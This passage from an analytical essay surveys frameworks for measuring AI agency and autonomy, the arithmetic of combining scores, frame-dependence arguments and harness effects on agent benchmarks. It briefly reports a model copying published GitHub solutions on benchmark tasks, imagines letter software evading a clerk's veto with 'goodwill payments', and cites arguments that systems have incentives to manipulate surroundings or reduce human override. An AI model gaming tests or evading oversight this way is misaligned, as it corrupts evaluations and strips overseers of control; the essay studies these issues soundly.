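The compendium by Lassiter and Bent, from September 2026, groups existing tests under a different set of dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence, which means keeping memory, context and intent consistent over time. The scheme comes from *The Term ‘Agent’ Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025), where a system must meet three minimum requirements before it gets a profile. It must change its environment in a lasting and measurable way, pursue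 goals through plans with several steps, and keep track of the state of its environment between interactions. Basic chatbots don't meet these requirements, so ChatGPT-3.5 on its own would probably get no profile.

Bent treats learning as a separate dimension, but it isn't one of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose a Functional Intentionality Test, based on the criteria that lawyers and philosophers use to infer intent. It rates purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. None of these five dimensions involves effects on the world, so a system could get full marks inside a sealed simulation. The three dimensions in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* are preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence.

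Other scales have more dimensions. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026), introduced in July, has seven, including creative agency and self-awareness. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) has ten, including planning, memory, embodiment and economic throughput.

Two frameworks that both rate autonomy may mean different things by it. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define it as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement. Their five levels are based on the user's role, in this order: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They illustrate each level with the same research assistant. At level 1, the user plans the research, and the assistant suggests searches and summarises reports. At level 2, the two share the work, and the user can take over at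 any time. At level 3, the assistant does the work, and the user can comment on it or pause it but can't take control.

The assistant's model and tools stay the same throughout, because Feng and colleagues regard autonomy as the developer's choice. They distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can use only a calculator has low agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. The letter-writer seems to belong at level 4 on their scale, with the clerk as approver, and the heating controller at level 5.

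Chojecki instead defines autonomy as the number of actions an agent takes without interruption, up to a cap, averaged over a set of tasks. An agent that finishes every task in three actions without help has low autonomy by this definition, but high autonomy by Feng and colleagues' definition. Chojecki's formula also doesn't measure whether the actions achieved anything, so an agent could raise its score by taking pointless actions.

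The tests that Lassiter and Bent collect vary just as much within a single dimension. Environmental interaction alone covers tool use, navigation, spatial reasoning, consistency and robustness. One measure of tool use adds 1 point when an agent uses the best tool, subtracts 1 for misusing a tool and half a point for ignoring a better one, and divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent with six good choices, two misuses and two missed tools scores 0.3. This score is useful for judging competence but not influence, because it doesn't account for the size of an action's effects. An agent that deletes a customer database with the wrong tool loses one point, even though the deletion may have a larger effect than anything else it does that day.

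### From ratings to levels and totals

Several frameworks combine their ratings into one result. The Functional Intentionality Test scores each dimension from 0 to 4, and the overall score is the unweighted average. Levels 1 to 4 start at averages of 1, 2, 3 and 3.6, and Chiappetta and Mahari want human oversight to increase with the level. Their only worked example is an imaginary assistant that drafts commercial contracts and scores about 3.0, at the bottom of level 3. If a rater scored it one point lower on one dimension, its average would be 2.8 and it would drop to level 2.

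The Autonomous Agency Scale measures how far a system acts on its own initiative. At level 0 it is inert, at 1 it only responds to requests, at 2 it follows fixed rules or schedules, at 3 it adapts to its context, at 4 it acts from its internal state, and at 5 it sets its own goals. Presgraves scores every dimension twice, once for when someone is using the system and once for when it is idle. To score 4 while idle, a system has to do something that no request, schedule or outside event triggered. Claude Code, which writes software, averages 2.29 in use and 0.57 when idle, a difference that a single average would not show.

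These scores depend more on what triggers a system's behaviour than on what the behaviour changes. The heating controller, which acts only when the temperature changes, couldn't score above 3 while idle even if it controlled every building in the country. A companion program that wrote poems overnight for no particular reader could score 4 on several dimensions.

Chojecki's total, the AAI-Index, shares its name with the index in *The Geometry of Benchmarks* but combines all ten scores into one number. Chojecki first converts the test result $r$ on each axis to a score between 0 and 1:

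$$x = \frac{r - L}{U - L}$$

Here $L$ is a baseline, such as the result of a well-tuned language model, and $U$ is a target, such as the result of a team of experts. Results below the baseline count as 0 and results above the target as 1. The index is a weighted geometric mean of the ten scores, which is the product of the scores, each raised to the power of its weight. The weights add up to 1. Chojecki chose a geometric mean to penalise systems that are strong on some axes and weak on others.

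### Who does the rating

| Framework | Who rates | Evidence | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four dimensions (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | The two authors | Descriptions of four systems | None reported |
| User roles (Feng and colleagues) | The three authors, for their examples | Public releases and demonstrations up to June 2025 | None reported |
| Functional Intentionality Test (Chiappetta and Mahari) | Nobody yet | One imaginary system | Left to future work |
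| Autonomous Agency Scale (Presgraves) | One person | Eleven months' use of one system, documents for five others | Unknown |
| AAI-Index (Chojecki) | Automatic scoring rules | Synthetic experiments | Resampling of tasks gives a margin of error instead |

The Autonomous Agency Scale is the only one of the last three that anyone has applied to real products, and the results show why a second rater matters. The top-scoring system is Airi, a companion that Presgraves discloses he built himself. It averages 3.71 in use and 3.86 when idle. Airi runs on an internal timer, which would normally count as a schedule and score only 2. Presgraves gives it 4 on six of the seven idle dimensions because he argues that the timer only provides computing time, while the content comes from Airi's internal state. He acknowledges that a rater who rejected this distinction would cap the affected scores at 2. If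 all six were capped, Airi's idle average would fall to 2.14, not far above the 1.86 of Hermes, an agent that improves itself on a nightly schedule.

Presgraves also presents Airi as the only system that scores higher when idle than when in use. The difference depends on one rating, which he raised from 3 to 4 in July 2026 because of features added the month before. Until then, Airi's idle and in-use averages were identical.

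He scored the other five systems mainly from documents, which may leave out a great deal. When Staufer and colleagues collected information on 30 agents, they found nothing public for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. A low score based on documents may therefore mean either that the system can't do something or that its developer hasn't said it can.

Psychologists have standard ways to check rating scales. A database at George Mason University (2024) records how well scales meet a list of guidelines. For example, designers should define the property, try the first version on at least ten people per question, and test statistically which questions belong together. One scale in the database, which measures how much agency people perceive in something else, meets all the guidelines. Perceived agency is different from agency, but the frameworks for AI systems would benefit from the same checks.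 On the Functional Intentionality Test, for example, a system gets 3 for purpose if it keeps its goals despite distractions, and 3 for temporal commitment if it keeps its long-term plans despite mild disruption. If these turn out to be nearly the same property, persistence makes up two fifths of the total score.

### Adding the ratings up

Even if raters agree on every dimension, how their ratings are combined can determine which system ranks higher. Suppose one system scores 1.0 for efficacy and 0.1 for autonomy, while another scores 0.5 for both. Averaging the scores ranks the first system higher (0.55 against 0.5), but multiplying them ranks the second higher (0.25 against 0.1).

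| Ratings | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The arithmetic mean adds the ratings and divides by two, so a high rating makes up for a low one. The geometric mean is the square root of their product, so a rating near zero pulls the result down however high the other is. Multiplying makes sense if harm requires both properties, since a system that can't affect anything is harmless even when nobody supervises it. But the first system could be a powerful tool that people control closely. A careless or malicious operator could do more damage with it than with the second system, so an assessor worried about misuse has good reason to rank it higher.

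A single zero makes the geometric mean zero. An AI system with no body would get an AAI-Index of zero if embodiment had any weight, whatever its other nine scores, unless the designer set a minimum score above zero. The choice of baselines can also change how systems rank. Suppose one system scores 0.9 and 0.3 on two dimensions and another scores 0.5 on each, with baselines at 0 and targets at 1. Their geometric means are 0.52 and 0.50. Raising the baseline on the second dimension to 0.2 turns 0.3 into 0.125 and 0.5 into 0.375, so the means become 0.34 and 0.43, and the second system moves ahead though neither system has changed. Baselines are likely to move in practice, because the standard for a well-tuned language model rises every few months.

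Most of the other ratings are ordinal, and averaging them treats every step as the same size. A system at levels 4 and 1 of the Autonomous Agency Scale averages 2.5, and one at level 3 on both dimensions averages 3. Nobody has shown that the step from level 3 (adapting to context) to level 4 (acting on internal states) is the same size as the step from answering requests to following a schedule. If it were three times as large, level 4 would count as 6, and the first system would average 3.5 and rank above the second. The Agency-Risk Index in *MI9* relies on the same assumption when it adds ratings from 0 to 3.

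Presgraves concedes that his averages assume equal steps and equal weights. Stretching or shrinking the steps can't reverse the order of his six systems, though, provided that the steps change in the same way on every dimension. If we sort each system's seven scores from lowest to highest, the system with the higher average never has the lower score at any position, either in use or when idle. Changing the steps can still change the gaps between averages, so Airi's average of 3.71 in use, against ChatGPT's 1.57, doesn't mean that Airi has more than twice as much agency.

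### One number or a profile

A regulator or an insurer has to make one decision about a system, and a single number makes that decision easier to check. If the weights are public, anyone can repeat the calculation and object to a weight. People who receive only a profile will still combine the grades, probably with weights they never state. Chojecki adds that a total that penalises weak spots discourages developers from building systems to do well on one set of tests.

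A total also hides trade-offs that matter for safety. A system that scores 3 on every dimension of the Functional Intentionality Test averages 3.0, and so does one that scores 4 for purpose, volition and temporal commitment, 3 for coherence and 0 for foresight. The second would pursue its goals persistently without foreseeing the consequences. Chiappetta and Mahari suggest limiting how far ahead a system plans as one way to reduce its foresight. If this cut the first system's foresight from 3 to 0, its average would fall to 2.4, which would move it down a level and qualify it for lighter oversight. A system that can't plan ahead may be worse at deceiving people, but it is also worse at noticing that it is about to cause an accident. Chiappetta and Mahari recommend different safeguards for different combinations of scores, so assessors would still need the score on each dimension.

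The acceptable grade on one dimension sometimes depends on the grade on another. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think full autonomy is undesirable unless, among other conditions, the system's efficacy is wholly contained. A weighted average can't express a rule like that, because each extra grade of autonomy adds the same amount to the score regardless of efficacy.

Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, goes further and argues that agency depends on how a system's components work together and isn't just their sum. On his theory, a system is an agent only if it has perception, intent, a sense of what matters in the situation, constraints and feedback. He imagines a personal assistant that notices a warning from work, a health alert and some family messages, and interrupts its user three times. It perceived everything correctly but failed to judge what was worth an interruption.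 The theory has not yet been tested in experiments, but the example is a problem for profiles of separate scores as well as for totals, because the assistant could score high on both perception and planning.

Profiles can still rank some systems without weights. If one system scores at least as high as another on every dimension and higher on one, it ranks higher under any weighting that gives every dimension a positive weight. This rule ranks three of the six possible pairs among Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's examples. For instance, it places the Waymo car above AlphaGo. It can't rank the car against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the car scores one grade higher on autonomy and efficacy but one grade lower on generality. Claude ranks higher only if generality has more weight than the other two combined. An assessor interested only in steering could reasonably leave generality out, because how many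 things a system is good at is separate from how much it changes. The car would then rank above the other three systems, and only the order of AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 would still depend on the weights.

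## The case that agency has no observer-independent value

The ranking of AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 depends on weights that an assessor chooses, and nothing about the two systems shows which weights are right. The other indices also need choices, such as a baseline, a list of outcomes or a target variable. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system has no definite amount of agency before somebody makes such choices. On this view, every measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame, which is the set of choices an observer makes about where the system ends, which variables matter, and what counts as a goal or as a change in behaviour.

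### Four properties of a thermostat

Abel and colleagues adapt their definition of an agent from Barandiaran and co-authors. An agent must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings (individuality), be the source of its own actions, have goals or norms (normativity), and adjust its actions according to those goals (adaptivity). Abel and colleagues try to show that each of these four properties depends on a frame, and they expect the same result for any other reasonable definition.

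An observer can draw the boundary of a household thermostat in several places, and each gives a system with different inputs and outputs.

| Boundary around | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor | Air temperature | An on-off signal |
| The heater | The signal, fuel | Heat |
| The whole house | Weather, fuel | Exhaust, heat lost to the street |

The boundary can also change the score. Suppose the living room needs heat half the time, the sensor sends the wrong signal one time in ten, and the heater always follows the signal. If an assessor calculates MEG for the goal of heating the room only when it needs heat, the heater alone scores the full 1 bit, because following the signal is the best it can do with the information it receives. The sensor scores only 0.53 bits, because the system being tested now includes its errors. The whole house also scores 0.53 bits if the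 indoor temperature still counts as an outcome. If only outcomes outside the boundary count, the house steers little other than its fuel bill.

Software has the same ambiguity. The boundary of a learning program could include its whole neural network and its random number generator, or only the network's last few layers. Abel and colleagues cite Jiang's result that even the optimal policy can depend on where the boundary is drawn.

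One could object that the heater and the house are different things, and that their different weights don't make weight depend on the observer. Abel and colleagues anticipate a similar objection. They reply that their case doesn't rest on the boundary alone, because the other three properties depend on a frame even after the observer has fixed the boundary.

When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the wall isn't the source of its own fall, whereas a bird seems to be the source of its own wingbeats. Abel and colleagues formalize this distinction using the causal test of Kenton and co-authors, whose result depends on which variables are in the causal diagram. An observer who includes only a thermostat and the room will find no agent, but one who also includes the thermostat's designers will find one.

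Any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always calls for 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the room to that temperature, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A goal under which all outcomes are equally good fits every system, whatever the system does. To exclude such goals, an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for goals that help with prediction. Abel and colleagues regard the choice of principle as arbitrary.

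Whether a system is adaptive depends on what counts as a change. A thermostat's output changes with the temperature but its rule stays fixed, so it is adaptive only if a change in output counts.

This last point seems the weakest, because an observer can report both facts about the thermostat without choosing between them, just as they can report someone's height without choosing a cut-off for "tall". The point about goals is much harder to answer, since no amount of ordinary observation can rule out the useless goals. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is purely philosophical so far, with no mathematical definition of a frame and no formal proof.

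### Mice, cheese and black holes

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They mainly criticize MEG, and most of their examples are variations on its mouse, which looks for cheese in a grid.

Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every route is equally good, so a mouse that wanders at random does as well as any mouse could, and they worry that the definition will count it as pursuing cheese. MEG avoids this because it subtracts the score for guessing at random, which leaves the mouse with zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score any mouse could get in that grid, so a mouse that searches every corner for cheese scores the same as one that doesn't care about it. They are right, and MacDermott and colleagues accept the point, since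 they treat a low score as a lack of evidence. An assessor who wants more evidence can test the mouse in a grid that has cheese.

A stone that craves cheese but can't move also scores zero, provided the assessor doesn't credit it with moves that it can't make.

Rajcic and Søgaard are less sure how to score a mouse that ends up in a black hole whether it goes left or right. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for anything its decisions have no causal path to. Here there is a path, because left and right lead to different places before the mouse reaches the hole. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the answer depends on how the assessor sets up the model. But the formula gives zero even without the theorem, because both choices have the same expected utility. The set-up affects the score only through the choice of target. A mouse that always enters the hole from the left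 scores zero if the target is being in the hole, and one bit if the target is entering it from the left.

MEG does not fully solve the problem of goals that differ only in detail. A mouse might want this piece of cheese or any piece. It might want to eat the cheese now, to claim it and eat it later, or it might be satisfied with the legal rights to it. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how, in general, to distinguish a goal with $n$ conditions from one with those conditions and one more.

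If the added condition never makes a difference in the situations tested, both goals get the same score. A mouse that always goes to the cheese, which has always been cheddar, gets 1 bit for wanting cheese and 1 bit for wanting cheddar. To separate the two goals, an assessor can put cheddar on one side and mozzarella on the other. A mouse that always chooses the cheddar still gets 1 bit for cheddar but now gets zero for cheese in general, because it would have got cheese either way.

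*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind, in which OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a square in a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key every time. This fits both the goal "reach the square" and the goal "reach the square and collect any keys". The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. Neither goal describes this behaviour exactly. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress. An assessor can run a similar test for any detail she thinks of, but she cannot test every detail that might matter.

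MEG is also hard to calculate when two mice compete for the cheese. Each mouse smells the cheese, watches the other and chooses a direction at the same moment. If mouse B sees mouse A walking away from the cheese, B has to work out whether A is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and A's choice depends in turn on what it expects B to conclude. Each decision is a cause of the other, so the causal diagram has a loop, and the usual method of calculating probabilities from causes to effects no longer works. Game theorists can look for a pair of policies that neither mouse would gain by abandoning, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Modelling what A believes about B's beliefs about A, and so on, also takes a great deal of computation. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that mutual influence makes goal-directedness intractable to model.

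Part of the difficulty comes from the example's setup, since two mice can't both see each other's choice before making their own. If each mouse sees only the other's previous step, the loop disappears from the diagram, though their plans still depend on each other. An assessor could also hold B's policy fixed, treat B as part of the environment and calculate A's MEG as usual. But that score would be valid only while B kept that policy, which is a serious restriction for AI systems that work among people and programs that respond to them.

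### Looking inside the system

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking for the goal inside the system won't settle these questions either. Two systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so a pattern that indicates the goal in one may not indicate it in the other. Part of a goal can also lie outside the system. A mouse may be looking for cheese with only something yellow in mind, and an astronaut may be on her way to Venus knowing only that she is heading for the Evening Star.

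They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than guessing, and they conclude that networks don't encode goals directly. The experiment doesn't establish this. The weights determine everything a network does, so if the two groups of networks sort the same points differently, the weights must contain information about which task was learned, and the program failed to extract it. Sorting points is also a doubtful example of having a goal.

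Arghal and colleagues had more success with GPT-OSS-20B, using its internal activity while it worked instead of its weights. They trained probes, small programs that read information from a network's activity. The better probes identified what was in each square of the grid about 70% of the time, and placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average, even in the largest grids. After the model had reasoned about its move, a probe could predict the move 66% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. About 58% of the model's mistaken moves would have been correct on the map decoded from its activity, which suggests that many of its mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from failing to pursue the goal.

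These results count against the claim that nothing relevant can be read from a model's internal activity. However, the prompt told the model where the goal square was, so finding the location in its activity shows that the model represented the location, but not that it had the goal of getting there. Changing the activity altered the model's moves only when the researchers changed every layer at once, and they say that establishing a causal link remains an open challenge.

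### Relative but exact

An obvious reply to both arguments is that a quantity can depend on a frame of reference and still be exact. A passenger walking forwards at 5 km/h through a train travelling at 100 km/h moves at 5 km/h relative to the carriage and 105 km/h relative to the track. Both figures are objective facts, even though velocity depends on the frame.

Velocities are easier to convert between observers than agency scores, though. The train's speed is enough to convert the velocity of everything on board, but an assessor who moves a boundary has to recalculate each system's score from that system's details, as with the heater's 1 bit and the house's 0.53. The closest thing to a conversion rule is the theorem on pseudo-terminal goals, which guarantees that, under its condition, moving the target from a distant outcome to an intermediate one never lowers MEG.

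A related worry is that ascribing a goal to a system is only an interpretation. In *The Veto Variable*, a paper about people's power to override AI systems, Clark (2026) replies that formal measures make the interpretation explicit, because they are defined relative to stated candidate goals. They do, but stating a choice doesn't justify it. Clark also concedes that a high score shows only that the behaviour fits some goal, which may not be the system's own. That is enough for Clark's argument, which holds that a very wide range of goals would give a system a reason to make people less likely to override it, but not for an assessor who needs to know what the system will do next.

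Rajcic and Søgaard are closer to this position than their title suggests. They accept that measures of goal-directedness may be useful tools, as long as people state the assumptions prominently and use the measures only in suitable settings. They propose simulating many agents in realistic surroundings and watching how goal-directed behaviour arises. But a simulation needs a frame too, because someone has to decide what to simulate and what counts as, say, persistence.

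### Testing frames by prediction

Some frames lead to much better predictions than others, and assessors can test this, which makes declaring a frame more reassuring. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, where each country votes on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and checked whether treating each country as a single agent predicted the new pollution levels.

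| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Error if predicting no change |
|---|---|---|
| Voters pay for the effect of their vote on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One citizen, picked at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

A boundary around the country works well under the first two rules and is worse than useless under the last. The test also needed a frame, because the simulation assumed that every citizen was an agent and the researchers chose the mathematical form of the countries' goals. Even so, the result could have gone against the researchers, as it did under one rule.

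Their framework also covers agents that respond to one another, which solves part of the two-mouse problem, though they note that the calculations can still require a lot of computation. It excludes empty goals by requiring a non-trivial agent to change its policy in some circumstances. The broken thermostat fails this requirement, and so does a working one unless the system's boundary includes its designers.

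Two different models of the same program can both predict its behaviour correctly. Some learning programs combine a critic, which tries to predict the reward, with an actor, which chooses actions that the critic rates highly. Neither part aims at the reward itself. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a simple case, modelling the pair as one agent that maximises reward also gives correct predictions. The one-agent model shows why the program has an incentive to manipulate its surroundings, an incentive that a standard analysis of the separate parts misses.

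In *A Matter of Time*, Amahury J. (2026) tries to ground agency in how a system maintains itself. A living cell, for example, rebuilds the structures that hold it together as they decay. This might distinguish a cell from a thermostat without relying on an observer's preferences, but the theory describes agency at particular timescales, so an observer still has to choose one.

Together, the arguments show that an agency score needs a frame. "This system has 6 bits of agency" is incomplete without specifying the frame, just as "the passenger is moving at 5 km/h" is. The arguments don't rule out a score with a declared frame, because anyone who adopts that frame and has the same data can repeat the calculation and should get the same number.

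To prefer one frame over another, assessors would first have to agree on something that both frames predict. They can't compare a frame built around the sensor with one built around the house if the first predicts signals and the second predicts fuel bills, but they could test both on the temperature of the living room after someone opens a window. They would also have to agree on how much extra detail a better prediction justifies. Otherwise they will usually end up with the most detailed frame, a physical description of every part with no goals in it. When two frames still do equally well, as with the actor and the critic, the choice depends on what the assessor wants to find out.

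For the firm's letter-writing software, it is unclear whether the clerk is part of the agent. An assessor could test this by telling the clerk to reject every letter that offers a refund. If the software starts offering "goodwill payments" of the same amount, a model in which the software has its own goal and the clerk is an obstacle will predict the letters better than a model in which the two form a single agent.

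## Why scores cannot simply be compared across systems

Declaring a frame lets other people repeat a measurement, but it doesn't show whether one system scored higher because it steers more or because its assessor counted something different. The units don't reveal the difference either, since empowerment, optimisation power and MEG are all measured in bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* began from the hope that optimisation would turn out to be like information, which people can measure on one consistent scale in any context, but so far it hasn't.

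### Three systems and three winners

An invented example shows how much the measures differ. A café owner ranks eight songs from best to worst. By default, a radio plays one of them, each equally likely. She can replace the radio with one of three systems, and an assessor treats her ranking as each system's goal.

System A has one button, which always plays the best song. System B has eight buttons, one for each song, and presses one at random. System C has two buttons, one for the best song and one for the worst, and presses the button for the best song 80% of the time.

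| System | Empowerment | Average optimisation power | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| B | 3 bits | 1.09 bits | 0 bits |
| C | 1 bit | 2.4 bits | 0.28 bits |

Empowerment depends only on what the buttons could do. Each button reliably plays a different song, so the score is the base-2 logarithm of the number of buttons, which gives $\log_2 1 = 0$, $\log_2 8 = 3$ and $\log_2 2 = 1$. B would still score 3 bits if it always played the worst song.

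Optimisation power depends on how the results compare with the radio's. The best of eight equally likely songs earns $-\log_2 \tfrac{1}{8} = 3$ bits and the worst earns 0, so A scores 3 bits and C averages $0.8 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 0 = 2.4$. B is equally likely to play each song, so it averages

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8} -\log_2 \frac{k}{8} = 3 - \frac{\log_2 8!}{8} \approx 1.09$$

This measure ignores the number of buttons, so A gets full marks for a result it couldn't have avoided.

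MEG depends on how a system chooses among its options. A has only one option, so an observer can predict its behavior perfectly without mentioning a goal. B chooses completely at random, so no goal predicts its choices better than chance. C makes the same kind of choice as the mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, so it also scores 0.28 bits.

Each measure ranks a different system first, and none of these rankings is wrong. B has the most alternatives, A gets the best results, and only C's choices favour the better song.

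Optimisation power alone can rank any of the three systems first, depending on how it is calculated. Suppose the baseline is what each system would do if it pressed its own buttons at random. A then scores 0 bits, C scores 0.8 and B still scores 1.09, so B comes first even though it behaves exactly like its baseline. If we correct for luck by subtracting each baseline's average score, A and B score 0 bits and C scores 0.3, so C comes first.

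### More choices, finer categories and longer horizons

Comparisons can also mislead even when everyone uses the same measure. If C chooses ten songs in a row, its MEG for the session is ten times as high, or 2.8 bits. A system with the same two buttons that makes a single choice, and is certain to play the best song, gets 1 bit. C scores higher although each of its choices is less reliable.

This order correctly ranks the systems by how much evidence there is that each pursues its goal, but not by how strongly each pursues it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a larger decision problem gives an observer more opportunity to see evidence of a goal. C's ten choices are typically about seven times as probable under the goal as under chance, whereas the single perfect choice is only twice as probable.

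Dividing by the highest possible score fixes this case, because C then gets 28% and the perfect chooser gets 100%. But a perfect choice among a thousand songs also gets 100%, and A's score becomes zero divided by zero.

A normalised empowerment score depends on the maximum it is divided by. C has 100% of the empowerment that two buttons allow, but only a third of what eight songs allow. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, divided by the most that any agent could achieve in the same environment. They estimated how much information an agent's actual actions carry about later states, so they measured the influence it exerted, not its capacity for influence. When they added boxes to a grid game or disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the agents' share of the maximum fell. That share can show whether an agent exploits the control available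 to it, but not which of two agents has more control, because an agent with little control available may use all of it.

Differences in goals can also make a comparison unfair. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two identical agents, one with an easy task and one with an impossible task. The commenter asks whether they should score the same because they are the same program, or whether the one that reaches its goal should score higher, and concludes that we should compare only agents with the same utility function. That seems right if the purpose is to compare programs, but an assessor who wants to know what happened would still want the successful agent to score higher.

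Dividing outcomes into finer categories usually raises scores. If the assessor records only whether a song comes from the better half of the list, A's optimisation power falls from 3 bits to 1. If she distinguishes four recordings of every song, and A plays the best of all 32, it rises to 5. A random chooser's average score also rises, from 0.5 bits with two equally likely outcomes to 1.09 with eight and 1.38 with 64, and it approaches 1.44 as the number of outcomes grows. A random choice among eight songs therefore scores higher on average than a system that picks the better of two songs 90% of the time, which averages 0.9 bits with a coin toss as the baseline.

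Recording more detail can't lower a system's empowerment, and it raises it if the system controls that detail. MEG is less predictable, and can rise when the assessor records less. If the assessor records B's choice only as "the best song" or "another song", chance gives each option 50%. But B chooses completely at random and plays the best song only one time in eight. The goal of avoiding the best song predicts this much better than chance does, so B's MEG rises from zero to 0.46 bits, which makes B look more goal-directed than C.

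A longer horizon has a similar effect. On the endless grid that Klyubin and colleagues studied, an agent can reach $2n^2+2n+1$ squares in $n$ steps, so the same agent's empowerment is 5.93 bits over five steps and 9.72 bits over twenty. In the café, C can produce $2^{10}$ sequences of ten songs (10 bits), while B can produce $8^3$ sequences of three songs (9 bits). An assessor who measured C over ten songs and B over three would conclude that C's two buttons give more control than B's eight.

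Measuring optimisation power also requires choosing how to combine results over time. As *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* explains, a preference order alone lets an assessor pick out a moment by its rank, such as the worst or the middle one, but not add moments together. In a typical run of ten songs, C plays the best song eight times and the worst twice. C scores 0 bits if judged by its worst song and 3 bits if judged by its middle song.

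### Which system gets the score

If the owner unlocks the other six songs, C's empowerment score rises from 1 bit to 3, even though its program stays the same.

An AI system's score depends on its set-up in the same way. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason before acting from an agent's prompt, the agent's estimated empowerment in the grid game fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01. Letting an agent see its last three steps raised the estimate in Tower of Hanoi from about 0.3 to 0.4. They also built a version of a shop's administration website where the agent had to find a username and password before it could do anything else. OpenAI's model GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts when it could remember one earlier step, and failed when it couldn't. Entering a valid username and password scored 0.27 bits on average, because it gave the agent access to much more of the site.

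More evidence comes from tests of whether AI systems complete tasks. These tests measure success, not agency, but an agency index would have to rate the same systems. A language model acts through a harness, or scaffold, the software that gives it tools, manages its memory, handles errors and determines when to stop. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on the same 100 programming tasks, twice each.

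| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

A different model ranks first under each harness. Zhang and colleagues compared each pair of models across each pair of harnesses and found that the order reversed in six of nine cases. However, three of the six reversals depend on a gap of half a percentage point, which is one extra success in 200 attempts. The team had also chosen models that were close on a public leaderboard, so the differences between models were likely to be small. The effect of the harness is more convincing, since changing the harness moved every model's score by at least 8.5 points.

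Small tests can exaggerate even this effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing one setting in the harness reduced GPT-4o's score on 15 customer-service tasks from 67% to 40%. But when the researchers repeated a test of another model without changing anything, its score rose from 73% to 87%.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 sets of tests to find out which rankings would carry over to new conditions. Their reliability coefficient is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences, so 1 is perfect. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with its harness, had reliabilities between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the underlying models had reliabilities between 0.15 and 0.84. More tasks would help very little, because with $n$ harnesses the reliability of a ranking of models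 can't exceed

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2/n}$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance due to lasting differences between models, and $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the variance that arises because different models do better with different harnesses. If the two are equal, a test with one harness can't exceed 0.5 however many tasks it contains, but a test with four could reach 0.8. Hardy and colleagues' estimates of the harness effect are probably rough, since nine of the 22 sets used only two or three harnesses each.

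Some evidence suggests that the harness does not always affect scores much. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, collects published scores that range from 23% to 39% for GPT-4o, depending on the harness, but only from 73% to 78% for the stronger Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that the harness affected cost more than accuracy for models with publicly available weights. However, the systems in its main results already solve between 87% and 99% of the tasks, which leaves little room for accuracy to change.

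Permissions greatly affected scores in the same project. One leading model had copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

*Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, concludes that comparing two such scores means comparing two systems rather than two models. This is even more true of agency. The same language model can only produce text when it has no tools, but can move money when it runs inside the firm's letter-writer with the bank password. "The agency of GPT-5.4" therefore has no single value until someone specifies the model's tools, prompt and permissions.

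### Estimates that only set a minimum

Assessors often can't calculate a score exactly and can only find a lower bound, a figure the true score can't be below. If one system scores at least 5 bits and another at least 3, either could have the higher true score.

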